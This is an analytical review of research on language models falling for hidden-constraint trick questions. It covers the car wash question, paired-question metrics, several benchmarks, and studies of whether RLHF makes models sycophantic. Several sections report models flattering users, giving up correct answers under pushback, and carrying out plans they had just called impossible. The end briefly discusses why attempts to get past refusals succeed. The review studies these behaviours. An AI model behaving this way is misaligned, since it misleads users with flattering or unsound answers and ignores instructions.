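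People should answer the same questions, with each person seeing only a few. Even a transfer ratio of 1 would leave a robustness gap if the model were still misled more often than people are. It would also be useful to let some participants practise on the eight kinds first. If people who have practised riddles do no better on hidden constraints, a model should not be expected to transfer perfectly either.

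Outsiders could come closest to testing whether a fix to a commercial assistant carries over by writing private variants of a trick as soon as it becomes famous, then trying them on versions of the assistant released before and after that point. Had someone done this for the car wash question in February 2026, later scores would be easier to interpret. Improvement on the public question alone would suggest a patch, while equal improvement on the private variants would suggest that the model had learnt to look for the hidden constraint.

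## Paired questions: does the answer follow the facts?

A model may recommend driving to the car wash because the car has to be there, or because it favors whichever option looks safer, regardless of the question. On an ordinary trick question, it gets full marks either way. For *The Model Says Walk*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere distinguished between these explanations by asking each question again with the hidden constraint removed.

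In one pair, the user first wants a car washed before a road trip, and then wants only to pick up a gift card from the car wash counter. The car wash is five minutes away both times. The model should recommend driving in the first case and walking in the second, so a model that always recommends driving gets the gift card question wrong.

Tang's BrainBench has no such pairs. Tang attributes models' failures on it to their giving the answer that is usually right for similar-sounding questions. A model's default answer can also be right, if it happens to be the cautious option.

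### Selectivity

The constrained answer is the one that the hidden constraint requires, such as "drive". Let *p*_A be the probability that a model gives it when the constraint applies, and *p*_R the probability that it gives the same answer when the constraint has been removed. Selectivity is the difference:

*S* = *p*_A − *p*_R

A model whose answers always follow the facts has a selectivity of 1. A model that always answers "drive", or always answers "walk", has a selectivity of 0 because its answer doesn't change with the facts.

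Balanced accuracy is the average of the scores on the two versions. On the version without the constraint, the right answer is the other option, which the model chooses with probability 1 − *p*_R. So

balanced accuracy = (*p*_A + 1 − *p*_R) / 2 = (1 + *S*) / 2

An ordinary trick test asks only the version with the constraint, so its score is *p*_A. Subtracting the balanced accuracy gives the amount by which the ordinary test flatters a model:

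*p*_A − (*p*_A + 1 − *p*_R) / 2 = (*p*_A + *p*_R − 1) / 2

If a model always says "drive", both probabilities are 1 and the formula gives 0.5. It scores 100 per cent on the ordinary test but 50 per cent on the balanced one, no better than chance. For GPT-5.4, the researchers measured a *p*_A of 0.916 and a *p*_R of 0.306. The formula gives 0.111, so the model's accuracy falls from 91.6 per cent on the ordinary test to 80.5 per cent on the balanced one.

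The result can also be negative, as with a model that always says "walk", which scores zero on the ordinary test and 50 per cent on the balanced one. In Wunderlich's ten-run test, 33 models never recommended driving. A model that always recommended driving would have come top, although its answers would have depended no more on the purpose of the trip than theirs did.

Balanced accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, but they don't inconvenience the user equally. Someone who drives to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, while someone who walks to get a car washed has to go home for the car. A lean towards caution may therefore suit users quite well. Selectivity measures whether the answer depends on the relevant fact, not how useful the advice is.

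### How distance changes the answer

If a model's answer accounts for the fact that the car has to be at the car wash, it should not change with the distance. The researchers tested this on seven open models with distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, using the coffee shop trips as a comparison.

The researchers added the word "Final:" after each question and measured the probability that the model would continue with "walk" or "drive", rather than having it write an answer. The decision score is the natural logarithm of the probability of "walk" minus the natural logarithm of the probability of "drive". It is positive when "walk" is more likely and negative when "drive" is. At +2.2, "walk" is about nine times as likely as "drive".

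If the constraint determined the answer, the car wash scores would stay below zero and hardly change with distance, while the coffee shop scores would start above zero and fall as the trip got longer.

| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Average shift | Car wash score first favours driving at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
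| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

The average shift is the car wash score minus the coffee shop score, averaged over all distances. It is negative for every model, so the purpose of the trip shifted their answers towards driving. But the car wash scores still fell with distance instead of staying flat. Qwen3-4B switched to driving at 1 kilometre for the car wash and at 10 kilometres for the coffee shop, as if needing the car were one consideration to weigh against a short walk.

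GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving at every distance, but it did not treat the constraint as decisive either. Its shift was only a quarter of Qwen3-4B's, and its curve also sloped downwards. It answered correctly because it barely favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough.

In a scenario about replacing a flat tyre, GPT-OSS-120B's shift was only 0.5, and it favoured walking at 10 metres. This result is weaker evidence because the expected answer is to drive to the tyre shop, even though the researchers elsewhere give driving on a flat tyre as an example of something one can't do.

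A sloping curve is not itself a mistake, since someone could be surer about driving 10 kilometres than 10 metres and be right both times. When the researchers varied the price at a cheaper shop that could not provide the service needed, five of six models rejected the shop at every price, although their scores also moved with the price. The researchers also report that the car wash and coffee shop curves correlate at 0.80 or more, but any two steadily falling curves tend to correlate strongly. Nobody has run the same sweep on people. The scores also show only which answer a model favours before it has written any reasoning.

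The researchers also directly compared the influence of distance and purpose by blanking out or replacing each phrase in turn. The effect of the distance ranged from half to 38 times that of the purpose, depending on the model and the replacement. They treat this as only a rough ranking, although the project page for *The Model Says Walk* gives a range of 9 to 38 times.

### Five kinds of hidden constraint

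The researchers wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark to see whether the problem extends beyond car washes. Its 500 prompts include 142 questions with a hidden constraint and 141 rewrites without it. Most of the others vary the strength of the lure or how openly the question mentions the constraint. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times, and another model, Qwen3-32B, marked the answers. The table gives the average scores on the questions with a constraint.

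| What the lure ignores | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| An object must be present | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| The means cannot do the job | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition fails | The car has a flat tyre | 93.3% |
| The place does not offer the service | A petrol station does not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| A step or time is wrong | The shop has already closed | 81.7% |

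The car wash question therefore belongs to the hardest of the five kinds, and results on it overstate how often models miss hidden constraints in general. Models also differed most on this kind. Llama 4 Scout scored 29.4 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.1 per cent.

In 19 scenarios with three strengths of lure, average accuracy rose from 70.0 per cent with the strongest lure to 84.3 per cent with the weakest. Some of that rise may be unrelated to the constraint. In the car wash scenario, the strong lure is a distance of 50 metres and the weak one is about two miles. A model that ignored the purpose of the trip would probably recommend driving two miles anyway.

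Without the constraint, average accuracy fell from 84.2 to 73.9 per cent, and 11 of the 14 models did worse. The ranking also changed a great deal. GPT-OSS-120B came last with the constraint, at 70.6 per cent, but scored 87.2 per cent without it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.9 per cent with the constraint and 63.0 per cent without it. If every wrong answer was the opposite option, GPT-OSS-120B's selectivity was 0.58 and Claude's was 0.52.

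However, the rewrites changed more than the constraint. The gift card version also dropped the road trip and the user's apartment, and the two versions in a pair differed in length by ten words on average. Qwen3-32B's marking was also least reliable on the questions without a constraint, where two human annotators agreed with it on 86.8 and 74.7 per cent of the answers, compared with between 89 and 97 per cent on the other questions.

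### A hundred closely matched pairs

The researchers then built CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs in which one small edit removes the constraint. The two versions differ in length by at most two words. Each scenario also has a version that states the hidden fact and another that adds an irrelevant clause of similar length and structure.

Five trained annotators rated each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of five chose the constrained answer when the constraint was present and at least four of five chose the other answer when it was absent. Two more annotators also had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

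Over three rounds, 100 of the 141 candidates passed, some after rewriting. One rejected scenario relied on the false claim that household bleach can't be used to chlorinate a swimming pool.

Ten models answered each of the 400 prompts seven times in July 2026. They had to choose one of two options, and a program extracted the choice, so no other model had to judge the answers.

| | *p*_A | *p*_R | Selectivity | Rank by *p*_A alone |
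|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 2= |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 2= |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 9 |
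| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 10 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, so it would rank first on an ordinary trick test. It ranks fourth by selectivity because it also gave the constrained answer in 18 per cent of the cases without a constraint. DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second, and GPT-5.4 falls behind two models that it beats on the ordinary score. GPT-OSS-120B beat Claude Opus 4.6 on the looser pairs but is well behind it here, so the ranking also depends on the quality of the pairs.

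With 100 scenarios, the sampling error on DeepSeek V4 Pro's selectivity is about six percentage points either way, so its lead over the raters is meaningless and the order of the top few models is uncertain. But the difference between those models and Llama 4 Scout is far too large to be due to chance.

The pairs also show which mistakes the models made. The counts here use each model's usual answer to each version, across 1,000 combinations of model and scenario. In 216 combinations, the model gave the constrained answer to both versions, even though one version no longer had the constraint. It followed the lure both times in only 62. All ten models made the first mistake more often than the second.

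Questions about an object that must be present were again the exception. The models missed the constraint in 27 per cent of their answers to these 16 scenarios, but were no more likely than usual to apply it when it was absent. GPT-5.4 got 47 per cent of these questions right and made no mistakes on the other four kinds of question. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all the questions about a required object right.

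### Why the human figure is optimistic

The human selectivity of 0.867 is probably too high because it comes from the same ratings used to choose which pairs to keep. Human scores on the selected ARC-AGI-2 tasks are probably too high for the same reason. The models' answers were not used to choose the pairs.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each rater has an 84 per cent chance of choosing the preferred answer to a question without the constraint. By luck, sometimes all five will choose it and sometimes only three. If the researchers keep only the questions where at least four do, average agreement on those questions is 90 per cent, which is what they observed. Correcting for the same effect on questions with the constraint lowers the raters' score only slightly, from 96.5 to about 96 per cent.

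Under these assumptions, fresh raters would have a selectivity of about 0.80, roughly the same as Kimi K2.5. Five of the ten models, instead of one, would then match or exceed people. The estimate assumes that the questions of each kind were equally hard, and the true correction could be larger or smaller.

Other features of the test favour the raters. Their choices defined the right answers, so a model with a defensible minority view counts as wrong. They were a fixed group of trained annotators, and some may have recognised revised versions of scenarios from earlier rounds. The researchers acknowledge that a proper baseline would need fresh raters. CORE-100 gives good evidence that the weaker models are less selective than people, but without that baseline it can't show whether the stronger ones are too.

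### Prompts that raise the ordinary score

If a model has the information that the car must be at the car wash but doesn't use it, prompting it to list what the goal requires should help. The researchers tried this on the 500-prompt test by telling models to list the necessary conditions before answering. They counted a prompt as correct only if all ten answers were right. The table shows the percentage of prompts correct before and after this instruction was added.

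| Model | All 500 prompts | With the constraint | Constraint removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8 → 74.8 | 71.8 → 82.4 | 58.9 → 70.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.2 → 57.8 | 66.9 → 57.0 | 28.4 → 58.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6 → 74.8 | 84.5 → 84.5 | 60.3 → 61.7 |

GPT-5.4 gained nine points overall and improved on both kinds of question, so it had not just become more cautious. Llama 4 Scout's overall gain is misleading, because the model became worse at the questions the prompt was meant to help with.

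GPT-5.4's improvement did not carry over to CORE-100. With the same prompt, *p*_A rose by 0.4 percentage points and *p*_R by 4.9, so selectivity fell slightly. The 500-prompt test used looser pairs and required all ten answers to be right, so some of the gain there may reflect more consistent answers. The researchers did not isolate the cause.

They had planned twelve comparisons on CORE-100, testing three prompts on four models. Even if no prompt had any effect, twelve independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result. They therefore used the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are several tests. One comparison passed, in which asking DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into the required steps or resources raised the model's selectivity by 0.041. Two others would have been significant without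 the correction, but both were decreases in selectivity.

A fourth prompt, which was not one of the researchers' twelve, was an instruction to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. It reduced DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.311, almost entirely because the model began applying constraints that were absent.

Jo's STAR result has two possible explanations, because Jo scored the instruction only on the version of the car wash question where driving is right. STAR may have helped the model account for the constraint, or it may just have made the model more likely to recommend driving. Asking the gift card question under the same instructions would help distinguish between these explanations.

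Li, Krishnan and Padman, who also worked on *The Model Says Walk*, used an earlier set of 100 scenarios in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) and reported much worse effects from prompts. They found that asking the same four models for step-by-step reasoning increased mistakes on the questions without a constraint by 40 to 64 percentage points, compared with at most 1.3 points for the same kind of prompt on CORE-100.

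The marking may explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-32B mark every answer. In a check for *The Model Says Walk*, a different model marked 120 CORE-100 answers to questions without a constraint. It agreed with the program on only 25 when its instructions still described the constraint, and on all 120 when the instructions were neutral. If a similar problem affected Qwen3-32B, it marked many right answers as wrong. Li and colleagues also report an accuracy of −0.02 for Claude Opus 4.6, which is impossible. CORE-100 is the better evidence, although it tested only one wording of each prompt.

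### What the pairs imply for the two explanations

A gap in the training data may explain the failures on questions about an object that must be present. GPT-5.4 answered every question about the other four kinds of constraint correctly, and two models answered all of the presence questions correctly, so the failures don't come from a general limit of language models. Nobody has checked the training data, though, so this explanation is still a guess.

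The weaker models could also use the hidden fact once it was stated. Stating it raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80 to 97 per cent and GPT-5.4's from 92 to 97, while adding an irrelevant clause of similar length changed no model's accuracy by more than about two points.

A shortage of trick questions does not as easily explain why models apply constraints that are absent. These mistakes look more like those on altered riddles, where models often answered as if the original trick were still there. In both cases, the answer follows the question's general appearance more closely than the changed fact. This would be a robustness gap if people made the mistake less often, but the human figure is optimistic, so it does not settle whether people do better than the best models.

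Fixing a coverage gap carelessly could even cause such mistakes. Suppose a developer trains a model on many questions where the cautious option is right, and *p*_A rises from 0.4 to 0.9 while *p*_R rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The ordinary score improves by 50 points, but selectivity stays at 0.3. The model has learnt to prefer the cautious option but is no better at telling when it applies. Training on both versions of each question would reward it for telling them apart. The researchers did not train any models, so their results can't show whether this works or whether it would help with other tricks.

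They also make no claims about how the models arrive at their answers. They changed the wording of prompts and measured the answers, which shows what the answers depend on. When they call a cue causal, they mean only that changing it changes the answer.

Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of two open models to tell whether a question included its constraint. It was right 94.5 per cent of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B, and they conclude that the models represent the constraint but often fail to use it. However, the two versions of a question also differ in wording, and the classifier may have relied on that difference.

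They also replaced part of each model's activity with its activity on a version of the question that states the constraint. This shifted Qwen3-14B strongly towards the right answer, by 6.4 points on the same logarithmic scale as the decision score, but had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B. The experiment covered one layer in each model, so the constraint may still influence GPT-OSS-20B's answer through other layers. Repeating both experiments on CORE-100, where the two versions of a question are almost identical, would make differences in wording a less likely explanation for the results.

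## Why a model that knows the fact still falls for the trick

An assistant that recommends walking to the car wash may have gone wrong in one of three ways. It may never have learnt that a car has to be at the car wash to get washed. It may have learnt this but answered without using it. Or it may have mentioned the fact and recommended walking anyway, as Claude Opus 4.1 did in half of its runs in Opper's test.

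The remedy depends on why the model fails. Adding a missing fact to the training data would help a model that doesn't know it, and practice on similar questions would help a model use a fact it already has. Neither would do much for a model that states the problem and then carries out the request anyway, a failure more likely caused by what the training rewarded.

Asking the model about the fact directly helps distinguish the causes. If it can't correctly answer whether a car has to be at the car wash, it lacks the fact. If it can, but its response to the trick never mentions where the car is, it probably failed to use the fact. If the response states the problem but complies anyway, the response alone shows that the model recognized the problem.

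### Missing facts

Missing facts are the least likely reason for a model to fall for an everyday trick. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, usually corrected its car wash answer after Jo's follow-up question. Missing facts matter more when a trick depends on specialist knowledge, although such questions are not simple tricks.

*AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 400 questions about health, finance and law. Each prompt confidently stated a false claim, beginning with "As we know", and then asked a question. Half the claims contradicted widely known facts and half contradicted specialist ones. A model passed if its response would let a reader see that the claim was false.

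If missing facts caused the failures, models should have done worse on the specialist claims. They did in finance, where average accuracy fell from 91.7 to 71.7 per cent, and in health, where it fell from 79.5 to 64.7, but in law it rose from 70.0 to 76.0. GPT-5 did best, with 90.2 per cent overall. Its scores on the two levels differed by only two or three points in health and law.

Szelestey and colleagues did not ask the models for the facts directly, so a failure could have any of the three causes. Some prompts also let a model answer well without addressing the false claim. One began with the claim that the cash-to-revenue ratio is a common measure of solvency and ended with a question about what a high debt-to-equity ratio indicates about a company. None of the six models corrected the claim.

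### Impossible requests hidden among numbers

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* presents SaliTrap, a benchmark built to distinguish models that miss a problem from models that mention it but comply anyway. Each of its 1,145 requests asks for a plan or calculation that rests on something impossible. In one, workers must carry 300 kilograms of sand to a building site in a funnel that has to stay open at the bottom. Each trip carries up to 8 kilograms and costs 8 yuan. The arithmetic is the lure, giving 38 trips for 304 yuan, but the plan is impossible because sand runs out of an open funnel.

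Other requests involve a compass in a strong magnetic field, starting to study the day after tomorrow to raise the mark on an exam already graded, and paying a supermarket with amusement park tokens. The requests contain an average of six irrelevant numbers each. A model passes only if it identifies what is impossible and gives no plan or result that treats it as possible.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, with 54.8 per cent. Another model sorted the failures by whether and when the response raised the problem. The table shows six of the 12 models. Its last two columns are estimates, because the published rates add up only if the rate for responses that never raise the problem also includes those that raise it late.

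| Model | Refused the impossible plan | Raised the problem early but complied | Raised it late | Never raised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 12% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 10% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 13.2% | 13% | 29% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 7% | 22% |
| Kimi-K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% | 9% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 17% | 42% |

GLM-5.1 passed half as often as Claude Opus 4.7, yet the two models overlooked the problem at almost the same rate. Nearly all of the difference in their pass rates came from what they did after raising it. DeepSeek-R1 scored about as low as Kimi-K2, but mostly because it failed to raise the problem.

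The researchers also report that GLM-5.1 complied in 86.2 per cent of the cases in which it was aware of the trap. They divided the early-but-complied responses by the sum of the early-but-complied and late responses, or roughly 44 by 51. This leaves out every response in which the model raised the problem and refused, as a model aware of the trap should. With those included, GLM-5.1 complied in about 56 per cent of the responses that raised the problem, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.7 falls from 53 to about 17 per cent.

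Even the corrected figures may be too high, because the marking rules count some useful answers as failures. The student who wants to raise an old exam mark also lists the fee for a retake. A response could say that the old mark can't change and then offer a study plan for the retake. If the plan is long, the rules count this as compliance, even though the response mentions the problem early and many people would want that answer.

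### Asking the models again

The researchers conclude that the models have the relevant common sense but that the framing of the task suppresses it. To test this, they took the cases in which four models had raised the problem early but complied anyway, and asked again in three ways. In the first, they added a hint that the premise might be impossible. In the second, they said the request contained an impossible premise and told the model to find it. In the third, they dropped the request and asked only whether a one-sentence statement of the impossibility was true. The table shows the share of these cases the models then got right.

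| New prompt | GLM-5.1 | Kimi-K2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 98.8% | 92.9% | 60.1% | 89.6% |
| Trap revealed | 98.9% | 92.8% | 95.5% | 90.4% |
| Bare statement | 96.5% | 90.1% | 94.1% | 91.3% |

When the trap was revealed or the task removed, each model corrected more than 90 per cent of the retested cases. But the models had already mentioned the problem in all of these cases, so it is hardly surprising that they could state it again. The researchers did not retest the responses that never mentioned the problem, where it was least clear that the model knew the fact. The retested cases made up about 60 per cent of GLM-5.1's failures, but only about a quarter of Claude Opus 4.6's and a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's.

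The new prompts were also leading. The bare statements, such as "a slotted spoon cannot hold liquid water", were true by design, so a model that agreed with everything would probably have passed. A better check would mix true and false statements and include the cases that the models had missed completely.

The researchers then tried three standing instructions on the whole benchmark. "Missed" in the table covers responses that raised the problem late or never.

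| Instruction | GLM-5.1 passed | GLM-5.1 missed | DeepSeek V4 Pro passed | DeepSeek V4 Pro missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 27.1% | 13.4% | 43.0% |
| First check whether the task is possible | 57.4% | 0.4% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Give a verdict, and stop if it is impossible | 43.8% | 0.2% | 32.1% | 1.2% |
| Warning that the premise may be impossible | 47.8% | 5.1% | 34.7% | 12.2% |

The third row is the best evidence that complying is a separate cause of failure. GLM-5.1 almost always raised the problem, but it passed less than half the time. In up to 56 per cent of its responses, it said the task was impossible and supplied the plan anyway, even though the instruction told it to stop. Without any instruction, that share was at most 47 per cent, so in some cases where GLM-5.1 had missed the problem, it now raised the problem but still complied.

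However, the rising scores do not show better judgement, because every request in SaliTrap contains a trap and a model that called every task impossible would score 100 per cent. With paired questions, prompts that raised the ordinary score did not reliably raise selectivity. Researchers could test a model's judgement by replacing the funnel with a bucket and checking whether the model then works out the number of trips.

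The benchmark can't show how common these failures are, because the researchers kept requests that models failed. The target rotated among Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a target avoided the trap in a request, a model rewrote the request to hide the trap better. Repeating each test five times removed most one-off failures, but selecting requests this way still lowers the scores, especially for the four targets.

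SaliTrap also has no human baseline. All 12 models failed the same 207 requests, which could reveal a weakness they share, but people might also get those requests wrong or answer them differently. For example, a person skimming six prices and distances might miss the funnel too.

Within each of the four kinds of trap, requests with more numbers had lower pass rates. This fits the idea that the lure and the hidden constraint compete, and that each extra number strengthens the lure. But the researchers did not add numbers to otherwise identical requests, so the requests with more numbers may also have been longer or better disguised.

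### What RLHF optimises

RLHF is a natural suspect when a model states a problem and complies anyway, because people may prefer assistants that do what they ask. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the usual training objective. Averaged over the training prompts, it is

*J* = average of (*R* − *D*/β)

For each prompt, *R* is the average score that the reward model gives to the language model's answers. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of those answers have drifted from the starting model's. A larger β reduces the penalty for drift, so training can move the model further from where it began to get higher scores.

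If the training could find the best possible answers to each prompt separately, the result would be

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × *e*^(β × score)

where ∝ means "proportional to". RLHF therefore reweights answers that the starting model might already have given. An answer with a high score becomes more likely, but one that the starting model almost never gives may stay rare.

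The car wash question can illustrate this. In the standard model of preferences, the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. Suppose raters preferred "drive" to "walk" 71.5 per cent of the time, the rate at which the Rapidata crowd chose it. Those odds are about 2.5 to 1, so with β at 1, training multiplies the model's starting odds of saying "drive" by 2.5. A model that starts at 50 per cent rises to 71.5 per cent, but one that starts at 5 per cent reaches only about 12 per cent. With β at 4, the second model would reach about 68 per cent.

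Training on people's choices can also teach a model their mistakes. More people answered the question about dirt in a hole with the lure, 27 cubic feet, than with the right answer, so the same calculation would push a model towards the lure. Real raters might do better in both cases, because they compare finished answers, and one of those answers may explain the catch.

The objective also explains why RLHF constrains behaviour mainly on prompts like those used in training. *J* is an average over the training prompts, so other prompts don't affect it. Suppose the training prompts include nothing like the car wash question, and two models answer all of them identically. Both models have the same *J*, even if one would answer "walk" to the car wash question and the other "drive". The objective therefore gives no reason to prefer either model.

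RLHF still affects answers to new prompts, because the same parameters produce all of a model's answers. Practice on one kind of question can help with another, but the objective doesn't measure whether it does. The drift penalty also measures changes only on the training prompts. The reward model learnt from comparisons on a limited set of prompts, so its scores on very different ones may be inaccurate. Coverage gaps are therefore likely wherever the training prompts lack a kind of trick. Other forms of training have the same problem.

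### Whether preferences reward agreement

Sycophancy means going along with what the user says or seems to want at the expense of what is true or sensible. It could explain why a model supplies a plan it has just called impossible. It is a less obvious explanation for the answer "walk", because the user in the car wash question states no opinion. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100 per cent of the time.

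The argument that RLHF encourages sycophancy goes back to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found sycophancy in five assistants across four tasks, then examined existing data on which answers people preferred. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models also sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

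The preference data had a bias towards agreement, but when Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They suggest that agreement was only one of several features that the reward model scored highly.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows the claim further by re-examining three sets of preference data and taking into account whether what the user said was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the effect varied in size between sets. The largest preferences for agreement often occurred where agreeing was appropriate, so an assistant trained on those examples would partly learn to agree with people who are right.

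Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement with a mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts.

Their analysis predicts that RLHF increases agreement on the first group of prompts and reduces it on the second, at least when the training pressure is weak. The effect is largest where the starting model's answers are split and nearly vanishes where it almost always gives the same answer. To test the predicted directions, they sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, agreement rose on the first group and fell on the second. This result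 was nearly guaranteed because the same score had defined the groups, but it confirms that the pattern holds for answers from a different model.

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. This shows that a change in training can make sycophancy much worse, but an update to a commercial assistant changes many things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of the effect came from RLHF.

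### The same model before and after preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models to find out which stage of training makes models sycophantic. The models' developers had published a copy from each stage. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user objected. Another measured how often it agreed with the user's stated opinion, where 50 per cent would be neutral. The third used requests for personal advice and measured, for example, how often the model reassured people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong.

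In the table, "example answers" is the stage of post-training that comes before preference training. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Pretraining only | After example answers | After preferences | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a right answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
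| Shares the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Flatters in personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points in those four but only 0.3 points across all nine. Flattery in personal advice rose mainly while the models were learning from example answers. The largest later increase, from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent in OLMo 3's opinions, came during reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, which doesn't involve human preferences.

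These results make it unlikely that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in these three models, but they do not rule out RLHF in general as a cause. The models learnt directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Models that had already gone through preference training wrote some of the example answers, so sycophancy from RLHF could have entered through those answers at an earlier stage of training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that larger models may differ. They also found that the preferred answers in all three datasets scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones on a measure based on the models' internal activity.

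Shapira and colleagues compared a model before and after standard RLHF with a reward model and found it more sycophantic afterward. They tested only one pair of models on one set of questions.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that studies disagree partly because they count changed answers. Whether an answer changes depends on how strongly a suggestion pushes the model and how strongly the model favored its original answer. On the logarithmic scale they used to measure both, a push of 2 toward the wrong answer changes the model's answer if the right answer led by 1, but not if it led by 3.

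Researchers tested 13 model versions from five families on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining alone, models already gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to an unreliable stranger's. Later training made all the models hold their answers more firmly. A released model may therefore change its answer less often than its predecessor while giving the user's suggestion just as much weight.

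Merely mentioning a wrong option also made a model more likely to choose it. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" makes no claim about the answer, but its effect was 50% to 100% as large as that of a professor's endorsement. This resembles a lure more than sycophancy, because the prompt doesn't express anyone's wishes or beliefs. The effect appeared before any RLHF, so preference training cannot have created this sensitivity to irrelevant cues.

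Giving in to a user's objection followed a different pattern. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every later version abandoned correct answers more often. In the Tülu 3 family, this happened most after training on example answers, and preference training reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it increased at each stage. When the user instead suggested a different answer, the later versions switched to it in 61 to 100 per cent of cases, and most did so almost regardless of how firm their first answer had been.

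Pretrained models gave up right answers very often in Yang and colleagues' test but seldom in Yao and colleagues' test. The first test used objections that gave reasons and cited sources, and another model judged the free-form replies. The second used a bare objection and took the model's answer from its choice of a single letter. Pretrained models are not built for conversation, so their results may depend heavily on such details. Yao and colleagues also cite a study by Blank and colleagues in which models' tendency to give way grew mainly during preference training.

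Few comparisons isolate the effect of RLHF, and those that come close give mixed results. None of these studies tested models on hidden constraints at each stage of training, so the claim that RLHF makes assistants fall for the car wash question is still a guess. Researchers could test it by giving the CORE-100 pairs to the published versions of OLMo and Tülu from each stage and checking whether selectivity rises or falls after preference training.

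### Two accounts of failed refusals

Similar explanations exist for why attempts to get round an assistant's refusals sometimes succeed. One is that training rewards the assistant both for following instructions and being helpful, and for refusing certain requests. Most requests involve only one of these aims, but some bring them into conflict, and the assistant sometimes complies.

Szelestey and colleagues suggest that a related conflict may explain some of the empty or unusable answers in their test. These were often answers to questions about pregnancy, mental health or treatment, where correcting a false claim may come close to giving medical advice. The researchers did not test this explanation, and some of the failures had simpler causes, such as formatting errors.

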